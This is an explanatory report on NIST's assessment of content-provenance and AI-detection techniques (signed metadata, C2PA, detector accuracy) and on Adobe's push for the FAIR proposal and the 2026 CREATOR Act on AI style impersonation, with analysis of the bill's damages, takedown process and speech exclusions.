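Metadata is much easier to read than a watermark and can hold far more, but anyone can edit it. Digital signatures make such edits detectable. A camera, for example, signs the photograph and its metadata with a private key, and a checking program uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature fits the file. A certificate authority, a company that verifies identities, certifies that the public key belongs to the named signer.

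A signed statement can be false even when the signature is valid. If the camera's clock was wrong, the signed date will be wrong too. A photograph of a staged scene can carry a valid signature, and a genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it with a false caption. Technically, the signature shows that the signer attested to the metadata, a function NIST compares to a notary's. Anything more depends on whether the signer usually checks its claims and whether the reader trusts it to do so.

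The proof of identity has weak points too. Certificate authorities differ in what proof of identity they require, and attackers occasionally compromise one. A camera that works offline has to store its private key inside the device, where a thief might extract it. Malicious software can trick a user into signing a different file from the one on the screen. Anyone can also issue themselves a certificate, so a signature can be mathematically valid even though nobody independent has confirmed the signer's name. It is not easy for checking software to make that difference clear to ordinary readers.

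### NIST's doubts about C2PA

NIST noted that the evaluation of C2PA's specification had come mainly from C2PA itself, through "harms modelling", in which developers list who might suffer from a system and how. C2PA's list included loss of privacy, economic loss, loss of dignity and overreliance on the system. NIST objected that this does not test whether the system delivers its benefits. It called for quantitative evaluation and said that outside analysis and adversarial testing could help, particularly because some third-party experts had raised concerns about the specification's security and complexity.

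To protect privacy, C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only when users opt in, but it cannot force careless or dishonest toolmakers to comply. NIST also noted that if a file links to further metadata on a website, the site's operator may be able to track people who check it. *Big Tech’s C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (Goldman, 2025) covered a later report that also criticised the standard on privacy grounds.

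Some of NIST's description is now out of date. In 2024, C2PA was still preparing its central list of trusted certificate authorities and did not specify a particular method for finding metadata through a watermark. Concern about the standard's maturity continued into 2025. That January, the US Department of Defense's *CSI Content Credentials*, which refers readers to NIST AI 100-4 for a fuller overview, supported wider adoption but called the standard "evolving" and warned that secure implementation often takes time.

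The "years away" caution about mobile devices was too pessimistic about when adoption would start, at least for signed metadata. Goldman reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced less than a year after NIST's final text, support C2PA. Support in one family of phones is not widespread deployment.

### Detection without marks

When content carries no mark, a detector has to infer its origin from statistical traces, and the accuracy figures NIST cites vary widely. Detectors do best on output from the generators they were trained on. On images from other generators, one 2023 paper reported accuracy of 61% to 70%, and a 2022 paper reported 50% to 62%. Guessing would give 50% on an even mix of real and synthetic images. A survey of video detectors found accuracy ranging from 62% to 99%.

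For text, NIST used AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Detectors did little better than chance on short passages. With about 750 words, the AUC rose to around 90%, and the best detectors stayed at about 80% or above on paraphrased text. Detectors also mislabeled human writing as AI-generated more often when the writer's first language was not English.

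Average scores can hide how harmful such mistakes are. In another hypothetical example that is not NIST's, a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, using a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It correctly flags 90 essays and wrongly flags 45, so a third of the accused students are innocent. Some researchers therefore set a very low rate of false accusations and report how much AI text the detector catches at that rate.

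*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) provides newer, mixed evidence on detection. It reports on a contest in which some teams built AI systems to summarise news and other articles, while other teams tried to distinguish the summaries from human ones. Eleven detection teams entered the first round and six remained by the third. The detectors were reasonably effective overall and improved between rounds, but some generators fooled most of them. The study tested only text written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, so it didn't cover the common case of a person editing AI output. NIST's own baseline generators were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors would work on today's strongest models.

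Detectors still seem to perform poorly outside the laboratory. NIST's *GenAI* page about deepfakes in 2026 cites a performance loss of 45% to 50% when detectors move from academic tests to real use. NIST's *PREP0003810 Job Description* (2026), for a project on real-time deepfakes, acknowledged that there were "no well-established metrics, tests, or standards" for measuring how well detection products cope with real threats.

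### No single technique, and what critics wanted instead

NIST concluded that none of these techniques is a comprehensive solution and that how well each works depends on where and how people use it. It suggested combining them, for instance by putting a robust watermark in an image and attaching signed metadata, which people can check if they receive the file intact. OpenAI and Mistral now use both.

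The World Privacy Forum, a research group, made seven recommendations on the draft. In *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance*, it asked NIST to consider human rights throughout its plans and to cover biometric data and the "digital exhaust" that metadata leaves behind. The final text acknowledges that leaked metadata could, in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses, but it treats this as a consideration for designers and sets no minimum protection. That omission might matter once legislators make these techniques mandatory, because watermark mandates could, as Masnick objects, expose people who never used AI.

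Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that marking may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content that appears genuine. NIST had warned of the same danger, and it cited a study in which provenance data lowered trust in manipulated media. But when the data appeared incomplete or falsified, participants trusted even honest media less than when they saw no provenance data. These risks are a good reason to test labels before platforms adopt them widely, but only a weak reason not to record the data, since experts can use it without displaying it to everyone.

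A more practical weakness is that NIST gives no threshold for deciding when a tool is good enough. NIST says that whether an AUC of 0.95 is sufficient depends on the context. That is correct, but an agency buying a detector or writing a contract would need a more specific answer.

### NIST's work since 2024

NIST has since put most of its effort into testing detectors. Awad and Iyer wrote the plan for a 2025 pilot on AI-generated images. In the 2026 text challenge, NIST asks for detection systems that judge whether AI wrote a passage and estimate how many readers will believe its main message. The agency has also published guidance on face morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that a face recognition system may match the result to both. The guidance is meant to help organisations detect this kind of identity fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to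 Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts*.

The work closest to becoming formal guidance concerns courts and police laboratories. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, updated in August 2026, describes plans to teach forensic examiners to test detection software themselves. They would receive sample media, scoring tools and a technical framework, and would try detectors on compressed or low-quality files like those in real cases. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning the project into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark.

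Watermarking has had less attention. NIST's image watermark challenge covers embedding and detection. In October 2026, NIST listed the challenge as under way but had not yet published the evaluation plan.

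## Adobe's requests to Congress, from the FAIR Act to the CREATOR Act

NIST dropped intellectual property from the final version of its report, but Adobe had been pressing Congress on artists' behalf since the summer of 2023. It asked for laws to keep provenance data attached to content and for a new right to sue people who use AI to imitate an artist's work. Congress has enacted neither, though three members of the House introduced the CREATOR Act, which would create the right to sue, in June 2026.

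### What Rao asked for in July 2023

Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, testified before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee on 12 July 2023. The *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (2023) urged Congress to include provenance requirements in AI legislation for everyone who "makes, uses, and distributes content". Platforms that received an artist's attribution data would have to keep it attached. Rao also asked for a federal right against AI impersonation and government support for a "Do Not Train" tag, which artists could add to their work through Content Credentials to keep it out of AI training.

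Taken literally, the first request would cover a teenager posting a drawing. It is also hard to reconcile with Adobe's description of Content Credentials as optional for creators, so that people who fear reprisal can leave them off. A law could exempt such people, but Rao did not propose any exemptions.

The proposed duty on platforms was more specific and better targeted. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao extended it to any product or platform that receives provenance metadata, and asked that they both preserve and display the metadata. All eight platforms that the Washington Post tested two years later would have violated this rule.

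The "Do Not Train" tag depends on the same rule, because a web crawler cannot read a tag that a platform has deleted. Senator Chris Coons, who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether Congress should require the tag. Rao saw an opportunity "to mandate the carrying of a tag like that", according to the hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Such a mandate would not by itself make AI companies obey the tag, but Rao hoped that they would with industry and government support.

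Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who testified at the same hearing, thought opt-outs were the wrong approach. She argued that developers can't remove what a trained model has learned from a picture, and that many artists don't know their work is in a dataset. Ortiz wanted developers to start with public domain works and license anything else. Her objections are strongest for pictures that companies have already collected. A tag could better protect new work, but not untagged copies that other people had posted.

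### Parsons on election content

Adobe's Andy Parsons presented the provenance requests to a Senate forum on AI and elections in November 2023. The *Written Statement of Andy Parsons* (2023) recommended that Congress stop platforms from stripping Content Credentials and require campaigns to use them. It also recommended that federal agencies publish good practice for state and local governments, and that the House and Senate put provenance data in their own content.

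Parsons argued that voters would learn little from a label that only reads "AI". A candidate might, for example, use AI to remove distracting objects from the background of a real photograph of her shaking hands with voters. A record of the edits would let readers judge whether the changes mattered. Parsons also dismissed automated deepfake detection as too inaccurate for the public to rely on and too slow, since millions of people may see a fake before anyone labels it.

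Adobe had already made its two main recommendations to the Federal Election Commission, which was considering a petition for a rule on AI in campaign advertising. The commission decided in September 2024 not to write the rule. Parsons also praised Executive Order 14110 for requiring agencies to label their content with provenance data, but the order only required OMB to write guidance on the subject.

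The COPIED Act overlaps with Adobe's provenance requests because it would restrict the removal of provenance information. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists it among the bills of the outgoing Congress and notes that it would also create liability for some AI training on copyrighted material, a provision Adobe had not requested.

### The FAIR Act proposal

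Rao called the proposed right against impersonation the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR. Adobe later called it the FAIR Act, but nobody introduced it as a bill. Rao told Coons that the subcommittee could work out the legal test through "6 months of deliberation".

Rao started from a limit of copyright, which protects a particular picture but not its style. Meyer (2023), in *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, reports that Rao argued this had not been a problem while closely imitating a style took a lot of skill and time, an obstacle that generative AI removed.

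Under the proposal, an artist could sue someone who used AI to intentionally impersonate their work for commercial gain. The artist could claim statutory damages, sums set by law that a court can award without proof of actual loss. That would help an illustrator who can't show how many commissions she lost to an imitator. In *Why AI?*, Rao added that the law should preserve people's ability to "evolve and innovate style".

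The defendant would be the person who misused the tool. Rao thought the tool provider's responsibility should typically depend on its contract with the user. The imitated artist has no contract with the provider, so under this approach she would usually have no claim against it.

Two other witnesses at the hearing disagreed with parts of this design. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, supported injunctions and actual damages for AI replicas of people but warned that statutory damages tend to be "a honeypot for opportunistic lawyers". Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group doubted that commercial gain was always the right test, since a fake recording with lyrics an artist would never sing can ruin a career even if nobody profits.

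Rao had described impersonation as covering both likeness and style, and bills on likeness came first. In December 2024 Adobe supported the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act, a House bill on AI replicas of real people, which lapsed when that Congress ended a month later. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the NO FAKES Act, a separate bill on voice and likeness, in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Neither bill was designed to protect a visual style.

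### What the CREATOR Act would prohibit

Representative Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, introduced the CREATOR Act as H.R. 9112 on 2 June 2026 with two Democrats, Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee. Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026) describes Adobe as championing the bill. It keeps the main features of the FAIR proposal but is much more detailed, particularly about who would not be liable.

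The *CREATOR Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give visual artists an exclusive right over "stylistic impersonation". The term covers a still image that AI generated wholly or in material part, if the image meets two conditions. First, someone must have intentionally configured, prompted, marketed or otherwise designed the AI system to emulate the distinctive visual characteristics that the public associates with an artist. Second, the image must reproduce a combination of those characteristics in a way that is likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source, sponsorship or approval, or "to affect the commercial market for the visual artist's work".

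The market alternative makes the right much broader than a rule against passing off fakes. Even if a seller avoids confusing buyers by writing "AI-generated, not by the artist" under a picture, the artist could still win by showing an effect on her market. The text does not require the effect to be harmful. Read literally, it would cover an imitation that increased demand for her originals, although a court would probably be reluctant to award her much for it.

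The characteristics must appear consistently in the artist's published work, and the public must associate them with the artist. Beginners and established artists who keep changing how they work would therefore often have no protection. Artists who qualify would not have to register. The right would last for the artist's life plus ten years, and heirs could renew it for up to 50 years after the artist's death.

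Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* states that the bill focuses on deliberate commercial impersonation and does not restrict fan work. The bill's text does not clearly support this. It prohibits "publicly distributing" an impersonation as well as selling one, and public distribution includes posting a work online "whether for sale or otherwise". None of the exclusions mentions fan art. A court might decide that the whole list of prohibited acts concerns commercial conduct, because it ends with "or otherwise commercially exploiting", but a fan who posts free AI pictures in a named artist's style could not be sure of that. Statutory damages would probably not apply, since the bill ties them to commercial exploitation.

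### One illustrator and three defendants

Suppose an illustrator is well known for night-time street scenes in teal and orange, with faceless figures. A seller types her name into an image generator, makes 20 different pictures and offers them online as prints "in the style of" her. She would have a strong case. Her name in the prompt and the listing is evidence of intentional design, and the prints compete with hers even if no buyer thinks she made them. She would still have to show that the seller knew the prints met the bill's definition, or deliberately avoided finding out.

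The bill sets statutory damages of $10,000 to $100,000 per work for a commercial actor who intentionally engaged in stylistic impersonation, or $200,000 to $2 million for 20 works. For willful violations involving intentional targeting, the range is $50,000 to $150,000 per work, or $1 million to $3 million for 20 works. A court would probably count 20 copies of one picture as a single work.

These are large sums for someone who may have taken in $800 from prints sold at $40 each. Statutory damages for copyright infringement ordinarily start at $750 per work. The boundary between the two ranges is also unclear, because intentionally imitating a named artist for money seems to amount to intentionally targeting her. Sag's worry about opportunistic lawsuits applies more strongly to this bill than to Rao's 2023 outline, which had no figures.

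The illustrator would have almost no claim against the company whose general-purpose generator made the pictures. The company would be liable only if it had both intentionally configured the system to impersonate a specifically identified artist and expressly marketed it as able to do so. Neither the system's ability to imitate her nor what users independently do with it would make the company liable. If the company also hosted the pictures in a public gallery, it would have to remove them after a valid notice to keep its protection as an online service.

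The artist also could not use the resemblance to show that the company had trained the system on her work. Under the bill, a system's mere capacity to produce similar images creates no "presumption, inference, or evidentiary showing" about its training data. This clause is not expressly limited to lawsuits under the CREATOR Act, so a company might cite it in a copyright case. An artist could reply that another clause preserves copyright protection in full, and it isn't clear which argument would win.

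The third defendant is an app advertised as a way to "draw like" the illustrator. Its developer would be liable only if they both intentionally configured the app to produce stylistic impersonations and promoted it as capable of doing so. A developer who fine-tuned a model on her pictures but never advertised the fact could therefore escape this provision.

Damages against the app are harder to predict. If its users had made 10,000 images and a court counted each as a willful violation, the minimum would be $500 million. A court might instead decide that the developer had sold a service without itself exploiting any "work". The illustrator would then have to prove her losses or the developer's profits. An injunction would probably be worth more to her than either award.

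### Whether the law can define a style

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Politico that "style" can mean features common to a genre or features that make someone's work recognisable as theirs, according to Currier (2026) in *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic*. Smith (2026), in *Copping My Style*, likewise sees "a bunch of blurred lines" in the bill. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, had told the 2023 hearing that it was hard to draw the line between improper use of a likeness and free experimentation with style, and suggested leaving it to the courts.

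The bill excludes genres, artistic movements and commonly used visual styles. Van Duyne told Axios that it relies on an "ordinary observer test", meaning that an ordinary person could easily see the imitation. That test works well enough when a seller has typed an artist's name into a prompt and printed it on the listing, but the name proves only that the seller intended to imitate the artist. An illustrator who paints teal-and-orange streets with faceless figures, for example, must still show that the public associates such images with her, and a defendant will look for other artists who paint them.

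The CREATOR Act defines an artist as a human individual, and well-known examples of AI imitation do not always fit that definition. The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* begins with the wave of AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The studio could sue only if the style were publicly associated with a particular person and the studio had acquired that person's right.

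TRAILS's *AI Imitating Artist 'Style' Drives Call to Rethink Copyright Law* reports that some lawyers think AI's scope and capability should prompt Congress or the courts to consider protecting style anyway. They argue in part that nobody could previously imitate an individual creator so well and so cheaply. This is a good argument for some remedy, but it does not settle how to distinguish one artist's style from a fashion that many share.

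### Removal notices and speech

Most disputes would probably never reach court, because the bill gives platforms a reason to settle them by deleting the image. A notice must identify the artist and the material, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and give contact details. The sender need not offer evidence that AI made the image. Users who object must do so under penalty of perjury, and the platform may then restore the image after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender files a lawsuit.

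A human illustrator who works in a similar style could therefore lose two weeks of sales to a mistaken notice. The bill sets damages of at least $5,000 for each knowing and material misrepresentation in a notice, which may include failing to evaluate the image in good faith, but the illustrator would have to sue to recover them. Content Credentials showing how she made the picture might help her answer the notice, although the bill does not mention provenance data.

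Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, that the NO FAKES Act would add "another layer of internet censorship". The CREATOR Act is a different bill, but it relies on a similar removal process and applies it to something harder to recognise than a face or voice.

The exclusions for speech also have limits. The parody and satire exclusion covers works that comment on the artist or the style, so someone who used a famous illustrator's style to mock a politician would need the more general exclusion for commentary. None of the exclusions applies if the work commercially exploits an impersonation intended to mislead. The bill also states that it does not restrict speech protected by the First Amendment, which gives a defendant an argument in court but is little help to a platform deciding whether to delete a picture.

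### Training and Adobe's own interests

Ortiz objected mainly to companies taking artists' work to train their models. In written answers, Ortiz (2023) asked Congress for an express right to sue over training without consent, with statutory damages. The CREATOR Act would not provide that right, because it bars lawsuits under the Act that rest solely on how a company trained its system, except where another law already allows the claim.

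This follows from Adobe's position in 2023. Rao told the Senate that training "would typically be considered a transformative use", which favours treating it as fair use under copyright law, and asked the government to support access to data. Adobe meant the impersonation right to compensate for the economic harm that might follow. The right could benefit an artist whose style is in demand, but an artist whose pictures helped train a model that produces generic illustrations would gain nothing, because nobody has impersonated her.

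Leaving AI training out of the bill may make it easier to pass. Giella reports that the White House considers training on copyrighted material lawful and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. The TRAIN Act, a separate bill, would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work.

Adobe sells a generative AI system, Firefly. When the company set out the FAIR Act in September 2023, Meyer pointed out that Adobe would benefit from a law that targets the impersonator rather than the vendor. The CREATOR Act has the same design. Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms largely supported the bill because one federal framework would be easier to follow than a patchwork of state laws. The endorsements her office published include those of artists, the Graphic Artists Guild and BSA, a software trade association whose board Rao once chaired.

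Adobe may have a second commercial interest. In 2023 Rao said the company was testing a way for artists to license their styles, so that customers could pay to make pictures in an artist's style. The CREATOR Act would make style a form of property that artists can license or sell. That might bring them income, but clients with more bargaining power could demand the right as a condition of work. An illustrator who signed it away might then need permission to sell AI-assisted pictures in her own style.

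None of this makes the design unreasonable, because the seller chose to imitate the illustrator and took the money, while the maker of a general image generator can't check every prompt against every living artist. The bill also doesn't favour Adobe over its rivals, since it protects general-purpose systems whether their developers licensed the training images or scraped them from the web.

Adobe describes the threat as mass imitations that anyone can make in seconds at no cost. In practice, suing sellers one at a time is a poor remedy for that, particularly when many are anonymous or have no money. Artists would probably rely on removal notices most of the time, the part of the bill with the greatest risk of mistakes.

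The bill has made little progress. It went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *CREATOR Act* still listed it there at the end of June. By then Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Burgess Owens, a Utah Republican, had joined as cosponsors, according to PolicyRisk. There is no sign of a hearing or vote since, and Giella's late November survey of AI copyright bills does not mention it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
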